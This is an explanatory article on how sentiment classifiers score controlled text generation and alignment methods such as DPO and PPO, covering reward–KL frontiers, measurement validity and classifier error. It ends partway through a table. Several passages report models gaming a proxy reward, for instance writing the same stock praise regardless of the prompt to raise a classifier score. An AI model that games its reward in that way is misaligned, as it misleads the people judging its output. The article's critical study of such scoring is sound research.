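# Automatic scorers for controlled text generation: how sentiment classifiers and length measures are used to test alignment methods, and when their scores can be trusted

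## Controlled text generation and the scorers used to judge it

Controlled text generation means producing text that must have a property chosen in advance, such as a positive tone, a given topic or a certain length. Some researchers want such text for dialogue systems or advertising. Others use the task to test methods for steering or aligning language models, because the request is simple and a program can check the result.

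In one small test, a developer trained *gpt2-imdb-pos*, a language model on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, to write favourable film reviews and published truncated samples from before and after training. Given the opening words "I love John's work", the model continued "but I actually have to write language as in w..." before training and "and I hereby recommend this film. I am really..." after. A sentiment classifier, a program that sorts text into positive and negative, scored the first sample −1.90 and the second 4.16.

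Those scores are logits, the raw numbers a classifier computes for each label before turning them into probabilities. With a logit *p* for "positive" and *n* for "negative", the probability of "positive" is e^*p* / (e^*p* + e^*n*), so it depends only on the difference between the two. A companion notebook, Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, gives both logits for two hand-written sentences. "This movie was really bad!!" gets 2.34 for negative and −2.73 for positive, a 0.6% probability of being positive. With "good" in place of "bad", the logits are −2.29 and 2.56, and the probability is 99.2%. For the sentences about John's work, only the positive logit is public. If the negative logit is roughly the same size with the opposite sign, as it is for the hand-written pair, the probability of "positive" is about 2% before training and over 99.9% after.

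Most people would accept the high score. The low score is odder, because "I actually have to write language as in w..." is closer to nonsense than to complaint, and a two-label classifier has no category for nonsense.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far. It writes by choosing one token after another, starting from a text called the prompt. In controlled generation, the output must also have a requested property, called an attribute. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, express ordinary generation as a product of next-token probabilities, p(x_i | x_<i), and controlled generation as the same product conditioned on the requested attributes C, p(x_i | x_<i, C). They also require the text to stay fluent, helpful and varied, and note that positive text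 is not inherently better than neutral text.

*A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) divides controlled attributes into semantic ones, such as sentiment or topic, structural ones, such as the order of events in a story, and lexical ones, such as words that must appear. It lists length under format control, along with the fixed word counts of classical Chinese verse.

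### How researchers control the text

One family of methods trains the model on texts with attribute labels, so that a label or a learned prefix later prompts it to generate text with that attribute. Lorandi and Belz (2023), in *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation*, describe a version by Qian and colleagues that keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains only short prefixes. It trains the positive and negative prefixes against each other, so that each encourages its own attribute and discourages the other.

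Other methods leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its token probabilities during generation. The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) passes the model's prediction to a small attribute classifier, uses the classifier's gradient to shift the model's internal state towards the attribute, then recomputes the next-token probabilities. DExperts uses two extra models, an "expert" fine-tuned on text with the attribute and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on text with the opposite attribute, and adds the difference between their predictions to the base model's. GeDi uses one extra model to predict the next token under both the desired and the undesired attribute, then applies Bayes' rule to compute, for each candidate token, the probability that the text has the desired attribute.

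Prompting is simpler. The user asks for a positive review in plain words, and nothing inside the model changes.

Preference training also changes the model's weights, but it learns from comparisons between outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to raise that predicted reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs of better and worse texts. In sentiment tests, a classifier usually takes the place of the human judges.

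Several of these methods can target the same attribute. For example, trlX, a software library for training language models, has three recipes for a positive-sentiment task. One uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to raise a classifier's score, another learns from film reviews labelled 0 or 1, and the third fine-tunes on only the positive reviews. Only the PPO recipe trains against a classifier, which matters when a classifier is later used to score the results.

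### The usual scorers

A scorer is any program that assigns a number or a label to generated text. For sentiment, it is nearly always a classifier trained on labeled texts. A common choice is Hugging Face's *SiEBERT*, a version of the language model RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on 15 datasets of reviews, tweets and other English text. It outputs 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Other classifiers score topic and toxicity, while keywords and length can be scored with a simple counting rule.

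| Attribute | Usual scorer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Classifier | DistilBERT fine-tuned on film-review sentences; DeBERTa fine-tuned on Yelp reviews |
| Topic | Classifier | BERT fine-tuned on AG News articles |
| Toxicity | Classifier | Google's Perspective API; DeBERTa fine-tuned on the Jigsaw comment data |
| Required words | String matching | Do "burger", "good" and "fries" all appear? |
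| Length | Counting | Number of words or tokens against the number requested |

Papers normally report a system's result as a control score, the share of its outputs that the scorer labels as having the requested attribute. They call this score "attribute relevance", "control effectiveness" or just accuracy. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) computes it as a percentage for each attribute and takes the average when a system controls several at once. Some papers instead report the average probability that the classifier assigns to "positive", which can differ widely from the control score. If a classifier gives each of ten reviews a 60% probability of being positive and the cut-off is 50%, the control score is 100% but the average probability is 60%.

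Sentiment is popular partly because so many others have used it. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) reviewed 110 papers that proposed a new model or control method and found that sentiment, topic and keywords were the most commonly controlled attributes. The other reason is that a classifier can score sentiment much faster than people can. At the settings in Hugging Face's notebook, a training run produces about 20,000 short continuations in about two hours on one graphics card, and each needs a score before the next training step can begin, which is too fast for a panel of annotators. A fixed classifier also gives the same text the same score every time, while people often change their answers.

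### Validity, reliability and comparability

A high control score may not mean that the text is positive. Psychologists and education researchers have long faced the same problem with tests, and the terms for discussing it come from them. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces a number for it. Their main example is socioeconomic status measured by income, which would understate the status of an artist with great wealth and little income. For sentiment, the construct is the attitude that a text expresses, and the operationalisation could be the label that SiEBERT assigns.

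Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree. Researchers most often assess it using three kinds of evidence.

Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. If SiEBERT and a classifier trained on different data rank five systems in the same order of positivity, their agreement supports both. The agreement counts for less if they share a weakness, since two classifiers trained on film reviews may both misread the same sarcastic sentence. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. This is a risk for generated text, because Colombo and colleagues, cited by Lorandi and Belz, found that automatic metrics often correlate better with each other than with human judgements.

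Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not track properties it is not meant to measure. If a sentiment score rises whenever reviews get longer, but readers notice no change in tone, the score is partly measuring length. Discriminant evidence can be hard to get because scores on different benchmarks often rise together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, whatever the benchmarks were meant to test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applies convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks, notes that its discriminant analyses do not account for a general factor behind such correlations. A stronger language model may well both follow requests about tone better and write more fluently, so a correlation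 between sentiment and fluency scores is weak evidence that the sentiment classifier is reacting to fluency.

Criterion evidence compares the score with an outside standard. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides it into concurrent and predictive forms. Concurrent evidence for a sentiment classifier would be its agreement with people who label the same reviews. Predictive evidence would be how well its scores predict a later outcome, such as whether customers rate a company's automated replies as friendly. Disciplines differ on whether criterion validity is part of construct validity or separate from it, but agreement with readers is the most important evidence for sentiment scores either way.

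Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the classical equation X = T + E, in which an observed score X is a true score T plus random error E. Its reliability coefficient is the variance of T across systems divided by the variance of X, so it is 1 when there is no random error and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The paper considers two sources of this error. The first is variation when a metric scores the same text twice, which may occur with a prompted language model but not with a fixed classifier. The second is the choice of test items, which affects fixed classifiers too. If a system's long-run control score is 83%, the score on a fresh sample of 1,000 independent continuations will typically differ from that by about 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point lead over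 another system is very weak evidence of a real difference.

A reliable score can still be wrong, as when a classifier consistently labels sarcastic reviews as positive. Noise also limits what a validity check can find. Xiao and colleagues note that the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a classifier's scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the human ratings only 0.6, the two cannot correlate above about 0.73, even if they measure exactly the same quality.

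Two scores are comparable if they were obtained in ways similar enough for their difference to be meaningful. Krause and colleagues tested GeDi's sentiment control on prompts from a collection of books and scored the output with a RoBERTa classifier. Zhang and Song tested their method, DisCup, on prompts from web pages and used a DistilBERT classifier. As Lorandi and Belz point out, nobody can tell from the published figures which method controls sentiment better. Each score may still be valid for its own texts.

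### Two roles for the same scorer

Xiao and colleagues follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in holding that people need to validate the inferences they draw from a test's scores, not the test itself. This distinction is useful for sentiment classifiers because researchers draw two different inferences from the same score.

Sometimes the classifier defines the target. HackerNoon's *Fine Tuning GPT 2 for IMDB Sentiment Analysis* reposts an appendix of the paper that introduced DPO, in which the researchers use SiEBERT as their "ground-truth reward model". The goal of training is therefore a high SiEBERT score, and the experiment measures how well each method achieves it. SiEBERT's mistakes don't invalidate this comparison. If it rewarded mentions of popcorn, a method that filled its reviews with popcorn would be optimising correctly. The scores still need to be reliable and comparable, but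 they don't need to agree with readers' judgements.

Other work uses the classifier as a substitute for human readers. A claim that a method "produces more positive text" is about how people would judge the text, so a control score of 95% supports it only to the extent that the classifier agrees with people on that kind of text. Agreement on human-written reviews may not be enough evidence, since generated text can fail in ways that human-written reviews seldom do. The half-sentence about having "to write language" is a mild example.

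In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish a background concept (positivity, in its loose everyday sense), a systematized concept (perhaps "the writer recommends the film"), a measurement instrument (the classifier) and the individual measurements. They complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. That jump is justified if the researcher defines positivity as whatever the classifier scores as positive. A researcher who wants to know how readers would judge the text has to specify the systematized concept and give evidence that the classifier measures it.

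In practice, people mix the two roles. The DPO paper explains in the same appendix that it used larger models partly because the default ones made the rewards "somewhat inaccurate". A reward that defines the truth cannot be inaccurate, so the remark makes sense only if the reward was also meant to match a reader's idea of sentiment. Presumably it was, since fewer people would be interested in a test of optimisation on an arbitrary function. The choice of larger models does not harm the paper's comparison of methods, but readers of such a paper have to check what the score is being used to show for each claim.

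### From style transfer to alignment

The scorer's older role is as a stand-in. In the 2010s, style-transfer researchers tried to change a sentence's tone while keeping its content, for example by turning "poorly maintained and dirty" into "well maintained and clean". They commonly used a classifier to check that the tone had changed. From 2018, large pre-trained language models made it possible to steer open-ended text as well. PPLM followed in 2019, and its 15 short prompts became a common test set. Lorandi and Belz's survey of sentiment control includes one paper from 2019 and eleven from 2022.

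Preference training is another approach to the same task. Hugging Face's notebook takes most of its settings from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also from 2019, but replaces the human preferences with a classifier's logit. The DPO paper later used a classifier to rank pairs of continuations in place of a human annotator, so classifiers that had once been used to check finished text now provided the training signal.

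## Testing an alignment method on film-review sentiment, step by step

The best-known test of this kind is in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO. The paper compares DPO with reinforcement learning on a task simple enough to have a computable best answer. The model gets the first few words of a film review and has to finish it favourably. A sentiment classifier scores the result, and that score is the reward.

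A model can score well by writing the same sentence of praise every time, so reward alone would overrate crude methods. The experiment therefore also measures how far each trained model drifts from its starting point, and compares methods by the reward they achieve for a given amount of drift.

### Earlier sentiment experiments

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran a "mock" sentiment task before training on human choices. They trained a small classifier on Amazon product reviews and used its log odds as the reward (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative"). A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, already fine-tuned on books, added 24 tokens to excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens. From each set of four continuations, a simulated labeller always picked the one with the highest reward.

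Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could measure how many choices a reward model needs to learn from. Training with a reward model learned from 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices worked nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score.

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, used film reviews from IMDb, a public dataset labelled by sentiment. A small GPT-2 was given up to 64 tokens of a review and generated 48 more, and a DistilBERT classifier scored the text's sentiment from 0 to 1. The unmodified model averaged 0.489. Training with PPO raised this to 0.602 with a limit on drift from the original model and to 0.838 without one. Without the limit, the model wrote stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the prompt. The researchers reported scores at four drift settings,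 which is close to the curve the DPO paper later plotted.

### The protocol of the DPO paper

1. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune gpt2-large, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, on IMDb reviews so that it writes plausible reviews before any alignment. (The main text has them training until convergence, the appendix for one pass over a subset.) The result is the reference model, from which they later measure drift.
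2. They take 25,000 prefixes of 2 to 8 tokens from IMDb reviews and sample four completions of each from the reference model, 100,000 in all.
3. Four completions make six pairs. SiEBERT, the classifier described earlier, decides which text in each pair is more positive, which gives 150,000 preference pairs.
4. They train models on these pairs with several methods, each at several settings.
5. After every 100 training steps, they have the model complete a set of test prompts and record its average reward and its average KL divergence from the reference model.
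6. They plot each of these measurements as a point, with KL on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical. The upper-left edge of a method's points is its reward–KL frontier, the highest reward it reaches at each level of KL.

The short prefixes matter because two to eight tokens seldom determine whether a review is favourable. After 64 tokens of complaint, a model could hardly write a positive ending without contradicting itself.

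| Method | What it learns from | Setting varied between runs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The preference pairs | β: 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| PPO | A reward model trained on the pairs or, in a variant called PPO-GT, the classifier's own score | Target KL: 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| Unlikelihood | The pairs, by raising the better text's probability and lowering the worse one's | Weight of the lowering term: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
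| Preferred-FT | Only the better text of each pair | Random seed |

The sweep had 22 runs. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL. It even beat PPO-GT, which is surprising at first because PPO-GT trains on the classifier's actual score, while DPO trains only on which of two texts scored higher.

### The objective and its optimum

PPO and DPO aim at the same objective. For prompts x and completions y, they look for the model π that maximises

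average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over completions generated by the trained model. If each of these completions is twice as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This value is for whole completions, and in practice researchers estimate it from samples.

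The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, π_opt, gives each text its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. This model is best because the objective for each prompt can be written as β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt.

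This solution also gives the best possible frontier, which is the highest reward any method could reach at each KL. If another model had a higher reward at the same KL, its objective would exceed the maximum, which is impossible. As β falls, the solution moves along this frontier. Neither DPO nor PPO can get above it, and a method's distance below it measures how badly the method optimises.

DPO comes from running the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r = β ln(π_opt/π_ref) + β ln Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for two completions of one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers one text is a logistic function σ of the reward difference. For a better text w and a worse text l, the training loss is

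−ln σ( β ln(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β ln(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)) )

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the model gives each text a 50% chance of winning. With β = 0.1, doubling the better text's probability and halving the worse one's raises the better text's chance to only 53%. To reach 90%, its ratio has to be about 3.5 billion times the worse text's. Because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, two 40-token texts can reach this gap if each token's probability changes by a factor of only about 1.32, up in the better text and down in the worse one.

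### How little drift the task needs

Suppose the reward is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and the reference model writes positive reviews half the time. This base rate seems realistic, since Ramamurthy and colleagues measured an average sentiment score of 0.489 for an unmodified GPT-2.

With β = 0.5, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability of every positive review by e², about 7.39, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Among 100 typical reviews from the reference model, the 50 positive ones get a total weight of 369 and the 50 negative ones keep a total weight of 50, so 369/419, or 88%, of the new model's reviews are positive. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.33 nats.

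| β | Share of positive reviews | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.69 |

(The table does not predict where a DPO run with the same β will end up. DPO's β applies to rewards implied by the pair labels, which need not have the same scale as the 0-to-1 reward used here.)

The same reasoning gives a minimum for any model, however its developers trained it. Let p be the share of positive reviews under the reference model and q the share under the trained one. Sorting the reviews into positive and negative splits the KL exactly into four terms:

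KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q · K_pos + (1 − q) · K_neg

K_pos is the divergence between the two models' distributions over positive reviews, and K_neg is the same for negative reviews. Neither can be below zero, so the first two terms are the least KL at which a model can reach the rate q. A model reaches that minimum if it changes only how often it writes positive reviews and keeps their relative probabilities the same. The optimum does this because it multiplies the probability of every positive review by the same factor.

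For p = 0.5, a rate of 90% needs 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats, and a rate of 100% needs ln 2 = 0.69 nats. A program can reach 100% without any training by sampling reviews from the reference model and discarding the negative ones. This method uses exactly ln 2 nats and takes an average of two attempts per positive review.

The minimum is somewhat higher if prompts differ in how often they lead to positive reviews. If half the prompts do so 20% of the time and the other half 80%, the overall base rate is still 50%, but reaching 100% positive reviews requires at least 0.92 nats on average.

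### Surplus divergence

The PPO runs in the DPO paper had targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. The lowest target is more than four times the amount needed for a perfect score on a yes/no reward, and the highest is about 17 times that amount.

A target of this sort usually works through a controller that Ziegler and colleagues introduced because runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. The controller lowers β when the model's KL is below the target, which weakens the penalty on drift, and raises β when the KL is above it. If Rafailov and colleagues used it in this form, the controller would have pushed a PPO run with a target of 3 nats to keep drifting after 0.69 nats would have been enough. PPO's early checkpoints do pass through low KL values, but the model has not finished training at that stage.

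Surplus divergence is the KL above the minimum for the rate achieved. In the four-term formula, it comes from K_pos and K_neg, so it measures changes in which positive or negative reviews the model writes. Suppose 1% of the reference model's positive reviews contain a stock phrase, and the trained model writes only positive reviews, all with that phrase. The shift towards positive reviews adds 0.69 nats of KL and the phrase adds another ln 100 = 4.61, for a total of 5.3. The control score is 100%, the same as the filter gets with a KL of 0.69 nats.

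Surplus divergence doesn't prove damage, though, because a model that had stopped making grammatical errors would also show some. Part of the surplus may also come from treating the reward as yes or no when the classifier gives a graded score.

With a graded reward, a model can also raise its score by shifting from mildly positive texts to very positive ones, which increases the KL too. If a third of the reference model's reviews score 0, a third 0.5 and a third 1, the average is still 0.5, but raising it to 0.9 now takes at least 0.56 nats instead of 0.37, and raising it to 1 takes 1.10 instead of 0.69. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an average of 0.9 would take at least 1.3 nats, an average of 0.99 would take 3.6, and no finite KL would bring the average to exactly 1.

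For any reward between 0 and 1, the yes/no formula still gives a valid lower limit if average rewards replace p and q. The gap between this limit and the true minimum depends on how the reference model's scores are distributed. Sentiment classifiers often give clear-cut texts scores close to 0 or 1, as Hugging Face's classifier did for its two hand-written sentences, so the yes/no case is probably the better guide to the film-review test. Still, a frontier may keep rising slowly at 3 or 4 nats simply because the last few hundredths of reward take that many nats to gain.

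Ziegler and colleagues' log-odds reward has no upper limit. If such rewards follow a bell curve under the reference model, a model can gain at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations, which is two at 2 nats and four at 8 nats. This fits their finding that reward kept rising with KL. It also makes their target of 8 nats look reasonable, which it would not be for a yes/no reward.

They approximated the best possible curve directly by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). PPO was still well below this curve after the 2 million training continuations used in the main experiments, but longer training closed most of the gap. The approximation fails at high KL because it depends on texts that the reference model rarely writes. These turn up roughly once in 3,000 samples at 8 nats and once in 160,000 at 12 nats.

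Their result suggests a more careful reading of DPO's win over PPO-GT. A perfect optimiser with access to the true score would reach the best possible curve, which DPO could at most match. PPO-GT must therefore have fallen short as an optimiser, because of its tuning, its training budget or something deeper in the algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues did make an effort with PPO-GT, running both an off-the-shelf version and their own, which had normalised rewards and further tuning. But they seem to have run each setting only once, so readers cannot tell how much a frontier would move with another random seed. When Ramamurthy and colleagues ran five seeds per setting, the sentiment score of PPO without a drift limit had a standard deviation of 0.06.

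Anyone repeating the test could add the best possible curve to the plot, which would show whether the leading method is close to the limit or merely ahead of weak competitors. A few hundred completions for each test prompt should be enough to estimate the curve up to about 4 nats.

### For and against a stipulated target

The main defence of the design is that researchers can examine possible causes of failure one at a time, because the classifier's score is the truth by definition. When a model trained on human preferences turns out badly, the fault may lie with the labels, the reward model that learned from them or the optimiser. The difference between PPO and PPO-GT shows how much performance is lost by having to learn the reward. Ramamurthy and colleagues isolated the effect of having fewer labels by training the reward classifier on only 2,000 labelled reviews instead of 20,000 and judging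 the results with a classifier trained on the full data. The sentiment score for PPO fell only from 0.605 to 0.598.

The DPO paper's summarisation experiment had no known target, so GPT-4 compared DPO's summaries with PPO's best ones. DPO won 47% of the time when GPT-4 had only to pick the better summary, and 54% when it also had to consider concision, so the wording of the prompt decided which method came out ahead. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Prompt wording can't affect the result in the sentiment test, where the target is the same fixed function for every method.

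The film-review task is also useful for finding bugs. *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards* (2024) applies reinforcement learning to arithmetic and to writing new games in a formal language. Before either experiment, it tests its modified training code on the film-review task, because earlier work had shown that the task was feasible. If a method fails on film reviews, the code is the first thing to check.

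One objection to generalizing from this task is that its labels contain no noise. The text with the higher score is always preferred, whether the scores are 0.51 and 0.50 or 0.99 and 0.01. By contrast, when Ziegler and his co-authors chose the most positive of four continuations, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers only 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

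This affects DPO directly. If labellers split 70 to 30 over a pair, the loss for that pair is lowest when the model gives the preferred text a 70% chance of winning, and going past 70% raises the loss. If the labels never conflict, the loss keeps falling as the two texts' probabilities move apart. A method could do well on such data and still handle disagreement or mistakes badly.

Another objection is that film-review sentiment is easy. The reference model already produces the desired sentiment about half the time, so training only has to make it more frequent. If the model succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, a perfect score would need a KL divergence of at least 9.2 nats, and the filter would need 10,000 attempts per text. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested tasks where the unmodified model seldom succeeds, such as writing a sentence from a set of required words. Supervised training beat reinforcement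 learning on those tasks, but reinforcement learning did better on film reviews. Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 human comparisons were enough for sentiment, but they used 60,000 for summarisation and had to keep collecting new ones during training to get the best results.

The sentiment test is also limited by model size, since models with 774 million parameters were already small in 2023. The DPO paper's other experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters, and the paper listed much larger models as a question for future work. On summarisation, DPO again did better than PPO, winning 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries against PPO's 57%, as judged by GPT-4. This harder experiment gives some evidence that the sentiment result carries over, which the sentiment test could not have provided.

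A model can also score well on a sentiment classifier without producing the text people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues compared a model trained on the classifier's score with one trained on 5,000 human comparisons, and labellers preferred the second in 77% of contexts. This figure probably overstates how large the gap is in general, because the classifier had learned from product reviews but was scoring fiction, and the labellers came from the same company as those who had supplied the training comparisons. Even so, the first model optimised its score well and still clearly lost to one trained on people's less precisely defined preferences.

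These objections don't weaken the claim the experiment was built to test, that DPO trades reward against KL efficiently. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that DPO "exceeds PPO-based RLHF in ability to control sentiment". If that means sentiment as readers see it, the reward-KL frontier cannot support the claim.

### Later uses

The test has stayed in use longer than the models it was first run on. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose new loss functions to replace DPO's. They selected the promising ones by their results on a dialogue benchmark, then tried them on film reviews, a task they had not used in the selection. They describe the classifier as "a proxy for ground truth", which is more cautious than the DPO paper's wording.

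Their preferred loss did slightly better than DPO on film reviews at some values of β and slightly worse on most measures of summarisation. It failed at low and high values of β, which may be the more useful finding. At β = 0.01, training got stuck and the model wrote mostly negative reviews, with an average reward of about 0.15. At β = 2.5 and above, training collapsed. The researchers suspect that the loss had trouble because the search had used only β = 0.05. A sweep over β on a small model can reveal such a fault with little compute.

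In 2026, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, used the film-review task to test a method that leaves the language model's weights fixed and adds small learned changes to its internal states as it writes. With gpt2-large and 2,048 test prompts, they plotted reward against KL for their method and for two rivals, with a published DPO model as the reference point. Their method matched the DPO model's reward at a KL of about 0.0166 per token, against 0.0183 for DPO. (These are averages per token, so they cannot be set beside the 3 to 12 nats for whole completions in the DPO paper.)

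Zhang and colleagues estimate, by interpolating between measured points, that the new method can reach the DPO model's reward with about 9% less drift. The plot shows only one DPO model, not a frontier, and a DPO run with a different β might also have reached that reward with less drift. They also note that they did not match training data or computing power across methods.

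## Choosing a sentiment classifier and working out its error

When researchers use a sentiment classifier instead of human readers, its mistakes can shift a control score by 20 points or more, depending on which classifier they choose.

### The classifiers in common use

Most of these classifiers are general language models that someone fine-tuned on reviews and uploaded to Hugging Face. They differ mainly in their training texts and in where the labels came from. (SST-2, in the table, is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.)

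| Classifier | Training texts | Source of labels | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiEBERT | 15 datasets of reviews, tweets and other text | Mixed | 93.2%, average over the 15 datasets |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | Passages from film reviews | Annotators | 91.3% on SST-2 |
| distilbert-imdb | Whole IMDb reviews | Star ratings | 92.8% on IMDb |
| T5, SST-2 | Passages from film reviews | Annotators | 95.2% on Yelp |
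| DeBERTa, Yelp | Yelp reviews | Star ratings | 85.7% on Yelp |

A sentiment classifier's accuracy on the dataset it was fine-tuned on is a poor guide to its accuracy on other data. Hugging Face's model card for *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* lists 91.3% accuracy on SST-2. In the tests published with SiEBERT, another sentiment classifier, the same model averaged 78.1% across 15 datasets and scored 80.6% on IMDb reviews. Its highest score was 89.7%, on Pang and Lee's film-review collection, probably because SST-2's sentences come from that collection.

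The comparison favors SiEBERT because it was trained on other texts from all 15 datasets. Hugging Face also describes a stricter test, in which the developers trained the model on 14 datasets and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points on average, so SiEBERT keeps most of its lead on unfamiliar text, at least when people wrote it.

Training a classifier on the kind of text it will score doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Lorandi and Belz tested three classifiers on Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa, the only one fine-tuned on Yelp, was the least accurate. DistilBERT reached 90.5% and T5 95.2%, although both were trained on film reviews.

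Documentation for a classifier can be incomplete. Hugging Face's documentation for *distilbert-imdb*, the classifier used in the company's positive-review notebook, gives the accuracy after one pass through the training data, but under intended uses and limitations it has only the words "More information needed".

### What two labels leave out

The IMDb dataset includes only reviews with at most 4 or at least 7 stars out of 10, and SST-2 omits sentences that annotators rated neutral. The reported accuracies therefore apply to texts with a fairly clear verdict. A two-label classifier will still label a plain plot summary "positive" or "negative", and its reported accuracy doesn't help predict which.

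The middle of the scale is hard even for a classifier with a neutral label. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) ran a three-label RoBERTa model on 17,012 app reviews and found that it agreed with the star ratings 79.3% of the time. Most disagreements were over three-star reviews, which people often write in clearly positive or negative language, so at least some of the mismatch came from the ratings. But the classifier also made errors. When two people labelled a smaller sample from the text alone, it matched their agreed labels 75.3% of the time, and it put some mildly positive and mildly negative reviews in the neutral class.

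A star rating also applies to a whole review, while the scorer in a generation test usually gets a fragment. A favourable review of a war film may spend its first 50 words describing hunger and burning villages before it calls the film a masterpiece. If the review is cut off after 48 tokens, the scorer gets only the description. A classifier trained on whole reviews may well label that fragment negative, even though a human reader couldn't tell from it whether the writer liked the film.

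SiEBERT's published figures give some idea of how much less accurate classifiers are on short texts. SiEBERT is 98.0% accurate on one collection of reviews but 87.0% accurate on the titles of reviews from the same source. DistilBERT falls from 84.7% to 65.5%. The 24- and 48-token continuations in the experiments described earlier are between a title and a full review in length.

Sarcasm is a different problem, because the star rating is usually correct. Someone who writes "two hours of my life well spent" and gives one star has labelled the review correctly but written it in words of praise. Negation and word order can also reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving most of its words in place. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts "We shouldn't respect people from minority backgrounds" with "Shouldn't we respect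 people from minority backgrounds", which has exactly the same words. A researcher can check for this kind of error by scoring pairs such as "I would recommend this film" and "I would not recommend this film".

Some classifiers' scores also depend on words that should make no difference. Hugging Face reports that the SST-2 DistilBERT gives "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" a 0.89 probability of being positive if the country is France and 0.08 if it is Afghanistan. In *Annals of AI bias*, the linguistics blog Language Log reports that the same classifier also scores some food names much more positively than others. If one method's texts mention France more often than another's, its control score may rise with no change in tone.

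### How errors change a control score

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of positive texts that it labels positive. The false-positive rate is the share of all other texts that it wrongly labels positive. A control score for positive sentiment adds up the positive texts that the classifier catches and the other texts that it lets through:

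observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Lorandi and Belz report recall and precision for each classifier on Yelp. Precision is the share of texts labelled positive that really are positive. The false-positive rate can then be calculated if the test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

If a test set has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, DeBERTa's recall of 72.86% means that it labels about 729 of the positive reviews correctly. Its precision is 98.02%, so it labels about 743 reviews positive in total. The other 15 or so are negative reviews, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. This fits the published accuracy, since DeBERTa labels 72.9% of positive reviews and 98.5% of negative reviews correctly, an average of 85.7%.

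T5 has a recall of 96.95% and a precision of 93.63%, which gives a false-positive rate of about 6.6%. The next table shows the control scores each classifier would produce if it made the same errors on a system's texts as on Yelp reviews.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Score if 50% are positive | Score if 90% are positive | Score if all are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
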